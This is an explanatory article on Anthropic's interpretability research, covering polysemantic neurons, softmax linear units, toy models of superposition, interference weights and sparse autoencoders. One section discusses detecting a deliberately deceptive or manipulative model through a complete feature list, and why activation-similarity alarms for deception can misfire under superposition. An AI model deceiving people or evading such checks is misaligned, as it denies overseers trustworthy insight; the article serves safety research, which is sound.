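# Anthropic's turn from neurons to features: superposition and dictionary learning

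## Neurons, features and what Anthropic set out to explain

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs, roughly as a programmer might reverse-engineer a program without its source code. This requires choosing which parts to study, and for some years the obvious choice was the neuron, the smallest unit in a network's design. Between 2022 and 2024, the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, replaced the neuron with the "feature" as its basic unit. A feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activity, and it usually involves many neurons at once. The change relied on two ideas. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network may represent more features than it has neurons, which would explain why neurons are hard to interpret. Dictionary learning is a family of methods for recovering those features.

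### The parts of a transformer

A neuron takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the neuron's activation. A layer's activation vector is the list of all its neurons' activations.

Large language models are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how every layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in, so the stream at any point is the sum of the original token's vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers move information between positions. MLP (multilayer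 perceptron) layers process each position separately through a row of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. In work on language models, "neuron" almost always means a unit in an MLP layer.

In an invented MLP layer with three neurons, French text might raise the activations by (2, 2, 1) and legal text by (1, 2, 1). A French contract would then raise them by the sum, (3, 4, 2). No single neuron identifies French. The middle one, for example, has an activation of 2 for both a French novel and an English statute. Subtracting the third activation from the first does identify French, because the difference is 1 for the novel, 0 for the statute and 1 for the contract. The layer represents French as a direction in three-dimensional space, the direction of the arrow (2, 2, 1). When French is more strongly present, the arrow is longer, for example (4, 4, 2), but points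 the same way.

### Clean neurons and mixed ones

If directions are what count, it is fair to ask why anyone expected single neurons to mean something. One reason lies in the architecture. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so the axes of an MLP layer's activation space, one per neuron, differ from all other directions in it. Anthropic's researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis. In theory the residual stream has none: layers read from it and write to it with linear maps only, so one could rotate the whole stream, rotate the surrounding weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically. (Real residual streams do not quite obey the theory. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* provisionally traces the deviation to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately.)

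A privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons during training but doesn't guarantee that they will. A better reason to focus on neurons was that some were strikingly easy to interpret. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020), the opening essay of an OpenAI project called Circuits, reported on thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Some neurons detect curves of a particular orientation. Others detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture, which helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background, and one detects dog heads from any angle.

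They offered seven lines of evidence for the curve detectors. Images optimised to excite the neuron show curves, as do the photographs that excite it most, and drawn curves also excite it. When a curve rotates, one detector stops firing and the next starts. The other three arguments concern the weights: one can read a curve-detecting procedure from the connections into the neuron, later neurons use its output to detect circles and spirals, and weights written by hand from this understanding largely reproduce the neuron's behaviour.

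For the follow-up article *Curve Detectors*, co-author Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated one neuron, 3b:379. His labels matched strong activations well but matched weak ones, which are far more common, less well. Weighted by size of activation, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the neuron's output. *Curve Detectors* attributes much of the rest to labelling errors and to curves too subtle for a tired human to notice. That is plausible, but it still leaves an imperfect match even for this showcase neuron. The article argues that if every neuron and connection were meaningful, a complete reverse-engineering of the network would be within reach.

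Olah and colleagues already knew that some neurons respond to several unrelated things. In InceptionV1, neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They checked whether these shared some subtle visual property, and found instead that the neuron responds to whiskers and eyes, to furry legs, and to shiny car fronts. They called such neurons polysemantic, and neurons that respond to one kind of input monosemantic. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, and nobody can interpret that weight on its own.

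Neurons in language models proved harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a small one-layer model in which one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page) and Korean text. Such neurons were typical. Elhage and colleagues had left MLP layers out of most of their 2021 analysis of transformers because they had made so little progress in understanding them.

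### Softmax linear units

Anthropic first tried to fix the network and keep the neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, trained language models with a new nonlinear function in the MLP layers. Transformers of the time often used GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, which is close to $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(1.7x)$ and treats each neuron separately. The replacement, SoLU, is

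$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x),$$

where softmax exponentiates every value in the layer and divides by the total. The neurons now compete with one another. An input of (4, 0, 0, 0) comes through almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) comes out as (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature that one neuron carries keeps its size and a feature spread over four shrinks to a quarter, which ought to push training towards giving features neurons of their own.

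With SoLU alone, the models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30 to 50 per cent smaller. The team then added a LayerNorm, which rescales a whole vector to a standard size, directly after SoLU, and the models matched ordinary ones to within about 5 per cent of effective size.

To test whether SoLU made neurons easier to interpret, some of the authors judged 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one at each of five sizes, from one layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters), without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, looking at about 20 passages on which it was most active, and marked it interpretable if a single rule covered at least 80 per cent of the strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, they marked about 60 per cent of the SoLU neurons interpretable, compared with about 35 per cent of the ordinary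 ones. Some of the SoLU neurons were very specific. One fired on numbers only when they were counts of people, and three others responded to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

In the 64-layer model, the share was 42 per cent against 33 per cent. That is a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be due to chance. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU scored roughly halfway between the two designs, so SoLU does not account for all of the gain.

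The researchers had another concern about the LayerNorm. If SoLU shrinks a vector because its activity is spread over many neurons, LayerNorm scales it back up. A feature with no neuron of its own could therefore pass through SoLU as a pattern of weak activations and regain its influence after the LayerNorm. Anyone who looked only at the strongest activations before the LayerNorm would miss it. One researcher tested this on a neuron for the words "left" and "right", sorting around a thousand examples from before and after the LayerNorm. Unrelated text was much more common among the weak activations after the LayerNorm than before it. He sorted the examples informally and not blind, but he thought the effect was too striking to be an artefact.

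"Softmax Linear Units" concluded that SoLU may make some features legible by hiding others more deeply. The paper also took the recovery in performance after a LayerNorm was added as circumstantial evidence for superposition, reasoning that the network could again pack features together. That inference is suggestive at best, since the team had added the LayerNorm to make training run better, and this may explain part of the recovery. The team later lost confidence in the interpretability test as well. The examples that activate a neuron most strongly turned out to be a poor guide to what it does at lower activations, especially in a network designed to make strong activations look clean. By 2023 the team had abandoned the search for an architecture with clean neurons.

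### What counts as a feature

The alternative was to leave the network's mixed neurons as they were and look for better units among their combinations. Olah and colleagues had already described features in 2020 as directions, meaning linear combinations of neurons, but they added that single neurons were usually the most helpful thing to talk about. At Anthropic, the default shifted from single neurons to combinations.

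In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three working definitions of a feature. The first counts any function of the input, but this would give "cat plus car" the same standing as "cat", and the features that interested them seemed more basic, recurring across models. The second counts only properties that people understand. This would exclude anything a network has discovered and people have not, such as a chemical structure that AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might use before any chemist had thought of it. They adopt the third, which defines a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

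The definition still relies on neurons, but they belong to a larger network that nobody has built. "Toy Models of Superposition" concedes that the definition is slightly circular and does not insist on it. The definition is also hard to apply, because no one can train the "sufficiently large" counterpart of a modern language model and look at its neurons. In practice, researchers tend to judge a candidate feature by whether it makes sense to them, which is the criterion the definition was supposed to avoid.

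Elhage and colleagues go on to list four properties that a layer's representation can have, each stricter than the last. It is decomposable if it splits into features whose meaning does not depend on the values of the others. It is linear if each feature $i$ has a fixed direction $W_i$, so that features present with strengths $x_1, x_2, \dots$ give the activation vector

$$x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$$

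as the French contract did above. Linearity concerns only this step from features to activations; deciding whether a text is French may take any amount of nonlinear computation.

A linear representation is free of superposition if the matrix $W^T W$ is invertible, where $W$ has the feature directions as its columns. This means that no feature's direction is a weighted sum of the others, so fixed weighted sums of the neurons' activations recover every feature exactly. This cannot hold when there are more features than dimensions. The strictest property is alignment with neurons, in which every column $W_i$ has just one nonzero entry, so each feature has its own neuron. The paper also allows for partial alignment, in which each direction involves only a few neurons.

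The authors expected decomposability and linearity to be widespread, and the two stricter properties to hold only sometimes. They based their case for linearity partly on evidence from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model. Researchers had found that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. Linear features are also easier for a network to use. A neuron starts by multiplying its inputs by weights and adding the results, so it can pick out a linearly represented feature in one step, whereas a nonlinear encoding would take several layers to decode.

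### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition is a hypothesis about how many features a layer represents. It is one possible explanation for polysemanticity, which is an observation about individual neurons, but people often treat the two as the same thing.

The three-neuron layer shows that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. All three neurons respond to both French and legal text, so all three are polysemantic, but the layer holds only two features in three dimensions. For the directions (2, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 1), the determinant of $W^T W$ is 9 × 6 − 7 × 7 = 5, which is not zero, so the matrix is invertible. Subtracting the third activation from the first recovers French exactly, as before, and twice the third minus the first recovers legal text. If the same three neurons also had to represent Korean and HTTP requests, there would be four directions in three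 dimensions, and no such combinations of activations could isolate all four features. Superposition in an MLP layer does imply polysemantic neurons, because the layer has more features than neurons.

Besides misalignment, another possible explanation is that a baffling neuron tracks a single property that people have not recognised. In the SoLU paper, Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that this might be so, but they find it simpler to suppose that a cat's paw and the front of a car have nothing deep in common.

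InceptionV1 provides one stronger hint. Olah and colleagues found a clean car detector in one layer, which looks for windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so the later mixing is hard to explain as a failure to tell them apart. Olah and colleagues interpreted it as a way of saving neurons, because cars and dogs seldom appear together and later layers can usually tell which one is present. This is a good reason to suspect superposition, but it comes from one circuit in one vision model and doesn't show whether a layer has more features than neurons.

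Nobody has that count for large language models either. A November 2026 review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still describes superposition in these models as a hypothesis. It points out that polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition and that dictionary learning can find interpretable features even without it, so the method's success does not settle whether superposition occurs.

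### Why a complete list mattered

Anthropic had a practical reason to care about the choice of unit. Elhage and colleagues wanted a way to gain confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people, and the most promising tool they saw was a complete list of the model's features. With one, they could make statements of the form "no feature in this model does such-and-such" and so begin to argue that certain kinds of mechanism are absent. The list would also help against dangers that nobody had thought to look for. A list of neurons would be enough if each feature had its own neuron, but under superposition it would not identify the features.

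Superposition also causes problems for cruder methods, such as raising an alarm when a model's current activation vector points in a similar direction to vectors recorded during known cases of deception. Unrelated features can have overlapping directions under superposition, so the similarity may not indicate deception.

A model with knowledge of the world will have some representation of deception, which it would need even to process a crime novel. So even with a complete list of features, Elhage and colleagues do not expect to show that no "deceptive behavior" feature exists. They hope instead to show that such features play no part in particular circuits. That requires knowing how the features connect as well as what they are. The list must also be complete, because one missing feature could be the one that matters.

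## How a network can represent more features than it has neurons

Before 2022, nobody had shown unambiguously that neural networks use superposition, which would make it harder to list all of a network's features. This is difficult to show in a language model because nobody knows in advance which features the model has. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained very small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen, so they could see whether and how the networks represented each one.

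### The toy model

The input is a list of $n$ numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. Each feature is active with probability $p$, independently of the others. When active, it takes a random value between 0 and 1, and otherwise it is zero. Each feature also has an importance $I_i$, which sets how much errors on it count.

The network compresses the $n$ features into a smaller number $m$ of hidden dimensions,

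$$h = Wx,$$

where column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that represents feature $i$. From $h$ alone, it then tries to reconstruct the input:

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^T W x + b).$$

To estimate feature $i$, the network takes the dot product of $h$ and $W_i$, which measures how far $h$ points along that feature's direction. It adds a bias $b_i$, a constant learned in training, and the ReLU turns a negative result into zero. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the squared error, weighted by importance:

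$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

If two features have directions at right angles, activity in one feature doesn't affect the estimate of the other. But $m$ dimensions have room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another. Any further feature has to overlap with some of the others, so its activity also shifts their estimates, an error called interference.

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 20 features and five hidden dimensions, where each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. They also trained a linear version, without the ReLU. The linear network kept the five most important features and discarded the other 15, however rare the features were. The ReLU network did the same when every feature was always active, but it represented more than five as the features became rarer. At first only the less important features shared dimensions,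 but eventually every feature did.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest possible case shows why the ReLU makes such a difference. Take two equally important features and a single hidden dimension. The network could keep the first feature and drop the second. Its best guess for the dropped feature is then the mean, $p/2$, and the expected squared error is the feature's variance:

$$\frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}.$$

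It could also store the two features in opposite directions, with $W = (1, -1)$ and zero bias. The hidden value is then $x_1 - x_2$, and the two estimates are $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. If only the first feature is active, at 0.8, the first estimate is 0.8. The second would be −0.8, but the ReLU makes it zero, so both estimates are correct.

This layout fails only when both features are active. With values of 0.8 and 0.3, the hidden value is 0.5, and the estimates are 0.5 and 0. Each is wrong by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. Both features are active with probability $p^2$, and the square of the smaller value then averages 1/6. With two estimates, the expected error is

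$$p^2 \times 2 \times \frac{1}{6} = \frac{p^2}{3}.$$

At $p = 0.1$, dropping a feature costs 0.031 and sharing the dimension costs 0.003. At $p = 1$, dropping costs 0.083 and sharing 0.333. The two costs are equal at $p = 4/7$. (These figures are a worked illustration of the paper's set-up and do not come from the paper itself.)

Without the ReLU, the estimate of −0.8 would stand, and there would be an error whenever either feature was active. Even with the best choice of biases, the opposite pair would then produce exactly twice as much error as dropping a feature at every value of $p$, so making the features rarer would not help. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through a version in which each feature is either on or off. In that version, no linear readout of the shared dimension can account for more than half of either feature's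 variance. With a ReLU, the share approaches 100 per cent as the features become rarer.

The same reasoning extends to larger networks. When features are rare, most inputs that contain any feature contain just one. For inputs with one active feature at full strength, Elhage and colleagues write the loss as

$$\sum_i I_i \left(1 - \text{ReLU}(\lVert W_i \rVert^2 + b_i)\right)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j \, \text{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i + b_j)^2.$$

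The first sum falls as the network represents features more fully, and the second is interference. In the linear network, both positive and negative overlaps add to the loss. With the ReLU, a negative overlap adds nothing to the loss here, and a slightly negative bias can also cancel a small positive overlap. But that bias also lowers the network's estimate of the feature when it is active.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, show that some superposition always reduces error in this model when features are independent and rare enough. If a network gives $m$ features a dimension each and ignores the rest, representing one ignored feature in the direction opposite one of those $m$ features removes an error proportional to $p$ and adds one proportional to $p^2$.

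### Abrupt changes

In the two-feature network, Elhage and colleagues varied how often the features were active and made the second feature from a tenth to ten times as important as the first. They trained ten networks at each setting, discarded the worst and averaged the others. The network stored only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions. The boundaries between these outcomes were mostly sharp, and they call them phase changes, by analogy with water turning to ice. The arithmetic above suggests that the boundaries are sharp because a different layout has the lower loss on either side of $p = 4/7$, so the best solution jumps from one to the other.

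Tom McGrath of DeepMind, in a comment published with the paper, solved a version without biases exactly and found that part of the boundary is gradual, with the best weights moving smoothly from one layout to another. He also found a fourth outcome. When both features are common and important, the network may point them the same way and blend them. In the two-feature example, outputting the average of the two for both gives a loss of $p/3 - p^2/4$, the same as dropping one and outputting its mean. A network without biases cannot output that mean for a dropped feature, so blending is an attractive substitute.

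Guo and colleagues studied much larger versions, with 10,000 equally important features of which 50 were active on average. In narrow networks, some features had directions of substantial length and the rest had directions with almost no length, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. As the researchers widened the network, the share of features it represented rose smoothly until it included all of them. So the change can be abrupt for a single feature while the network changes gradually. At every width they tested, the network represented more features than it had dimensions.

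Their theory also predicts how wide a network must be to represent everything. If $E$ features are active on average, the required width grows roughly as

$$E \log(n/E).$$

The width a network needs to represent all its features depends much more on how many are active at once than on how many exist. Below that width, most of the loss comes from features the network leaves out. Above it, the loss comes from interference and falls roughly in inverse proportion to the width. When some features are more frequent than others, the frequent ones get more room and the rarest are included last.

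### Fractions of a dimension

To measure how much room a feature has, Elhage and colleagues define its dimensionality as

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $\hat{W}_i$ is $W_i$ rescaled to length one, and the sum includes feature $i$ itself. A feature with a dimension to itself has $D_i = 1$. In an opposite pair, each feature overlaps fully with itself and with its partner, so $D_i = 1/(1+1) = 1/2$.

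Five equally important features in two dimensions can form a regular pentagon, which gives each of them 2/5 of a dimension. An active feature adds 0.31 times its activity to each of its two neighbours and −0.81 times its activity to each of the other two. The ReLU removes the negative values, and a negative bias suppresses the positive ones. In one such network, each feature was active 5 per cent of the time. When the researchers made one feature about two and a half times rarer than the others, the network stopped representing it and arranged the other four as two opposite pairs.

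They also trained networks with 400 identical features and 30 dimensions. The features' dimensionalities clustered at a few fractions, including 1/2 for pairs, 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedra. The paper says this looks "too elegant to be true" and may be partly peculiar to the toy model. Later work by Guo and colleagues gives some support to that suspicion, since they get good predictions for large networks by treating the overlaps as random noise, without any particular shapes.

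Correlations between features may matter more in practice. The toy networks put two features that tended to appear together at right angles if there was room. They usually put two features that never appeared together in opposite directions, since such features could not interfere on any real input. This fits the earlier guess about why InceptionV1 mixes cars with dogs.

### Sharing neurons, and computing with them

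Strictly speaking, the networks so far have no hidden neurons, because their hidden layer is linear and so, like the residual stream in theory, has no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues next put a ReLU on the hidden layer as well, which gives it one. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented a single feature when features were common. As features became rarer, neurons became polysemantic, each representing several features. At intermediate levels of rarity, the same network contained both kinds of neuron.

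This version has a weakness. The network has no use for the hidden ReLU, which only restricts how it can store information, and training tends to find ways round it. For example, positive biases can keep the neurons in the range where ReLU changes nothing. The researchers therefore gave the network a task that needs the ReLU, computing the absolute value of every feature. The inputs now ranged from −1 to 1, and the weights into and out of the hidden layer could differ. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, because

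$$|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x).$$

The network had 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. If it dedicated two neurons to each feature, it could handle only 20. When features were active at least 30 per cent of the time, every neuron responded to a single feature. At 3 per cent a few neurons were highly polysemantic, and at 0.1 per cent all of them were, so the network was computing absolute values with neurons that each served several features.

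The weights show one way to limit interference between features. A neuron might receive one feature with weight 2 and another with weight −1/2, and send its output on to them with weights 1/2 and 2. Each feature keeps its proper strength, since 2 × 1/2 = 1 and 1/2 × 2 = 1. But the first feature also reaches the second feature's output at four times its strength, while the second reaches the first's output at only a quarter of its strength. A second neuron then strongly lowers the second output whenever the first feature would have raised it, and the output ReLU sets any negative result to zero.

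Many neurons in this experiment had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for others. Their strongest activations would look clean and their weaker ones mixed, as in the SoLU models. However, the experiment does not show how much the network gained from sharing neurons among features. Making features rarer changes the task, so losses at different levels of rarity are not comparable.

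Later experiments found that networks do not always learn to compute this way. Shi and colleagues describe a series of studies in which 50 neurons had to apply ReLU to 100 features. Braun and colleagues (2025) found that their network did better than one handling 50 features perfectly and ignoring the rest, which they took as a sign of computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found that this advantage came from an accidental mixing of features in the set-up and vanished when they removed the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained a network on the task without this mixing. With squared error, the network handled half the features and ignored the others. When they penalised large errors more heavily, it spread each feature over five to seven neurons, and each neuron handled ten to 12 features.

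The 2022 experiment used a different task, computing absolute values, so these results do not overturn it. But they make it risky to assume that networks will compute in superposition whenever features are rare.

If only a few on-off features are active at once, the number a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. Adler and Shavit (2024) prove a much lower limit on how many new features a network can compute. They consider an architecture of fixed depth and numerical precision that must be able to perform any task in certain families, such as outputting a chosen list of "both A and B" features. With $m$ neurons, it can compute at most on the order of $m^2 / \log m$ outputs. For a wide layer, this is still far more than one per neuron. They also construct networks that come close to the limit. The limit may not apply to a network built for one particular task.

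### From toy networks to trained models

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results, so there is little doubt about what the toy networks do. But Elhage and colleagues set up the conditions that favour superposition by choosing the features, making them rare and supplying more of them than the network had dimensions. The experiments show that superposition can arise in ordinary training, but not how common it is in real models. Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

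"Toy Models of Superposition" gives reasons for expecting some of its results to carry over to real networks. Real networks contain polysemantic neurons, often in the same layer as clean ones. In InceptionV1, later layers detect more specific things, which are presumably rarer, and have a larger share of polysemantic neurons. The first MLP layer of a language model is extremely polysemantic, and it may have to separate rare cases such as the German and English senses of "die". The toy model would predict both patterns. The researchers expected superposition and the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons to generalise, but were much less sure about the geometry.

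The first two observations are weak evidence, because the superposition hypothesis was meant to explain them. The link with rarity is better evidence, but the authors already knew about the pattern in InceptionV1, and neither comparison measures how rare the features are.

The assumption that language has many rare features is easier to accept. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, including some of the paper's authors, who are presumably mentioned less than once per million tokens. In the two-feature example, dropping a feature that rare adds about a million times as much to the loss as storing it opposite another equally rare one. If real models face a similar tradeoff, training would very strongly favor sharing.

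Liu and colleagues (2025), whose work Shi and colleagues review, compared a toy model with real language models. In the toy model, when superposition is strong, loss falls in proportion to $1/m$, a power of −1. Across openly available language models, they fitted a power of −0.91 ± 0.04, which is fairly close. However, they treated each token as a feature and looked for superposition only in the final part of each language model, which turns its internal state into predictions. Other mechanisms could also produce a similar curve.

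Researchers in 2026 still disagree about how settled it is that neural networks use superposition. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, write of "ample evidence" that they do. Shi and colleagues are more cautious, noting that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition rather than other causes. The toy experiments justify taking superposition seriously, but Shi and colleagues' position seems closer to what researchers have measured.

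### Interference between the weights

If real models do use superposition, finding their features would still leave a problem with the connections between them. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, studies this problem in the 2022 network. Ideally, each input feature in that network would connect only to its own output, but in the pentagon the matrix $W^T W$ also connects every feature to its neighbours with a weight of 0.31. These extra connections affect the output but serve no purpose. They are by-products of the overlap, and the note calls them interference weights.

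The researchers trained two toy networks from different random starting points, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Anthropic had seen a similar pattern when it compared the weights between learned features and predicted tokens across two training runs of the one-layer language model of 2023. The resemblance suggests that interference weights occur in real models too, but the evidence is fairly weak because the researchers deliberately stopped training the toy networks early to make the resemblance closer.

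Discarding small weights would not solve the problem. In the 2023 model, the useful weights and the apparent interference weights of a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) overlapped in size. A more principled test removes one weight at a time and checks whether the network's loss gets worse. But the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of features, and the dictionaries Anthropic was training by 2025 had tens of millions of features, which makes at least a hundred trillion pairs. Estimates that need less computation, such as a weight's average effect on real inputs, showed some promise in the toy networks.

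Olah and colleagues think safety researchers can probably ignore interference weights, because training does not favor them, but they are not fully convinced. They ask readers to treat the whole note like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. If they are right about the problem, it affects any attempt to show that a particular circuit does not use deception features.

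## How sparse autoencoders extract features from neuron activity

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues proposed three ways to deal with superposition: build models without it, find the features in ordinary models after training, or combine the two. Anthropic's team tried all three. They expected a model without superposition to perform much worse than an ordinary one, but even a poor model would have been useful to study if each neuron represented one feature. They gave up on building models without superposition because removing it did not produce neurons that each represented one feature.

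### Why Anthropic gave up on clean neurons

Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron in the layer could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, because a feature can no longer be a combination of neurons. They found that the neurons were still not cleanly interpretable, and they use a single-neuron model to explain why.

Suppose that a text always contains exactly one of four equally likely features, A, B, C or D, and that each calls for a different next token. The neuron is either on or off. Language models learn by reducing cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. With no neuron at all, the model can only give each token a probability of 1/4, and the loss is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If the neuron fires for A alone, the model is certain when A is present and has to choose among three tokens when it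 is not:

$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 0 + \tfrac{3}{4} \ln 3 \approx 0.82.$$

If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has two tokens to choose between, and the loss is

$$\ln 2 \approx 0.69.$$

The polysemantic neuron does better, because an on-off signal carries the most information when it is on half the time. In a larger layer where only one neuron is active at a time, the same reasoning applies to the inputs that activate each neuron.

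The result depends on the measure of error. With squared error, both arrangements in this example have a loss of exactly 1/2, so training does not favor the mixed neuron. But language models do not train on squared error, and Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture could not make them fully monosemantic.

That conclusion may be too strong. The example shows only that features will share a neuron, not that those features will be unrelated. In a variation that is not in the paper, if A and B predict the same token, a neuron that fires for both lowers the loss to 0.35, while one that fires for A and C leaves it at 0.69. Training would then favour neurons that group related features, and people might find such neurons broad but easy to understand.

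Later work on image models fits this possibility. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata describes retraining InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that other researchers had devised to help deep layers learn. Cammarata had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, but counts 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons as easily interpretable in the new version. In smaller versions the neurons cover broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis, and results from a vision model can't show that the same changes would work for language. But they are a reason to doubt that the one-neuron example is conclusive.

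### Many unknowns and few measurements

Finding a trained model's features requires working backwards from a layer's activations to the features that produced them. Suppose a layer of two neurons represents three features, one along each neuron's axis and a third along the diagonal between them. If the activations are (3, 3), the diagonal feature alone could have produced them, at a strength of about 4.24. The other two features together could also have produced them, at a strength of 3 each, as could infinitely many mixtures of all three.

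Two measurements cannot determine three unknowns. But if the features are rare, one active feature is a much more likely explanation than two, so the best guess is that only the diagonal feature is active, though this guess will sometimes be wrong.

Compressed sensing is the problem of recovering many unknowns from few measurements when most of the unknowns are zero. In its exact form it is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that stays efficient on every case as the problem grows. Dictionary learning is harder still because the directions are unknown too. The algorithm has only a large collection of activation vectors, from which it must find both a set of directions and the few that are active in each vector.

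### The autoencoder and its training

A sparse autoencoder does this with a small network that has one wide hidden layer. Its encoder turns an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into an activation for each hidden unit $i$:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\right)_i.$$

The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the active units:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x}) \, \mathbf{d}_i.$$

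Here $\mathbf{b}_d$ is a fixed offset that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. Row $i$ of $W_e$ holds the weights that hidden unit $i$ applies to the layer's activity. A negative entry in $\mathbf{b}_e$ cancels slight overlap with other features, as the biases in the toy networks did. Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a direction of length one, and these directions make up the dictionary. A learned feature is one hidden unit together with its direction.

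Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise the average of

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x}).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. Minimizing it alone would reveal nothing, since an autoencoder with at least as many units as the layer has neurons could assign one unit to each neuron and copy the activations perfectly. The second term, an L1 penalty, is proportional to the total activity of the units. In the two-neuron example, copying (3, 3) with one unit per neuron incurs a penalty of 6λ, while a single diagonal unit gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of 4.24λ. The penalty therefore pushes training towards directions that can reconstruct each vector with little total activity, which usually means few active units. The constant λ controls the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and low activity.

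The sparsity penalty makes the reconstruction less accurate even if every direction is right. Suppose one feature is active with strength $s$, and a unit has exactly the right direction for it. The activation $f$ that minimises $(s - f)^2 + \lambda f$ is $s - \lambda/2$, so the unit underestimates the feature by $\lambda/2$. If the feature is weaker than $\lambda/2$, the unit stays at zero.

The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by making every $f_i$ tiny and every $\mathbf{d}_i$ long. Anthropic's 2024 version lets the lengths vary but multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction, which also prevents this.

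Some units stop firing during training and never start again. A ReLU's slope is zero wherever its output is zero, so training has no signal to correct a unit that outputs zero on every input. In 2023 the team periodically found these dead units and reset their encoder weights to match activation vectors that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. This let a dictionary of a given size represent more features.

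### Why Anthropic chose a weak method

Stronger dictionary-learning algorithms already existed. Many of them search for the best combination of directions for each activation vector, whereas an autoencoder estimates that combination in one pass, with a matrix multiplication and a ReLU. Bricken and colleagues chose the autoencoder partly because they had tried several classic methods and found significant problems with overfitting.

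Anthropic chose sparse autoencoders over classic dictionary learning algorithms for two reasons. First, an autoencoder can train on billions of examples. Second, the researchers worried that the classic algorithms might be "too strong" and recover features that the model itself cannot access. Recovering features exactly is an NP-hard problem, which a language model's later layers do not solve when they read from an earlier one. An autoencoder's encoder has nearly the same design as an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at recovering features from superposition.

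This argument is sensible, but it only shows a limit on what the autoencoder can find. The model may not actually compute every unit that an MLP layer could compute. A deep model can also process a feature through many layers, so a single encoder may be unable to compute some of the features that the model can.

The team also had no satisfactory way to score a dictionary. They tried a measure based on the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and its data, but it sometimes scored dictionaries with hundreds of units active at once above sparser ones. They instead relied on reading examples, counting how often units fired, checking the reconstruction error and testing the method on toy models whose features they knew.

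### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

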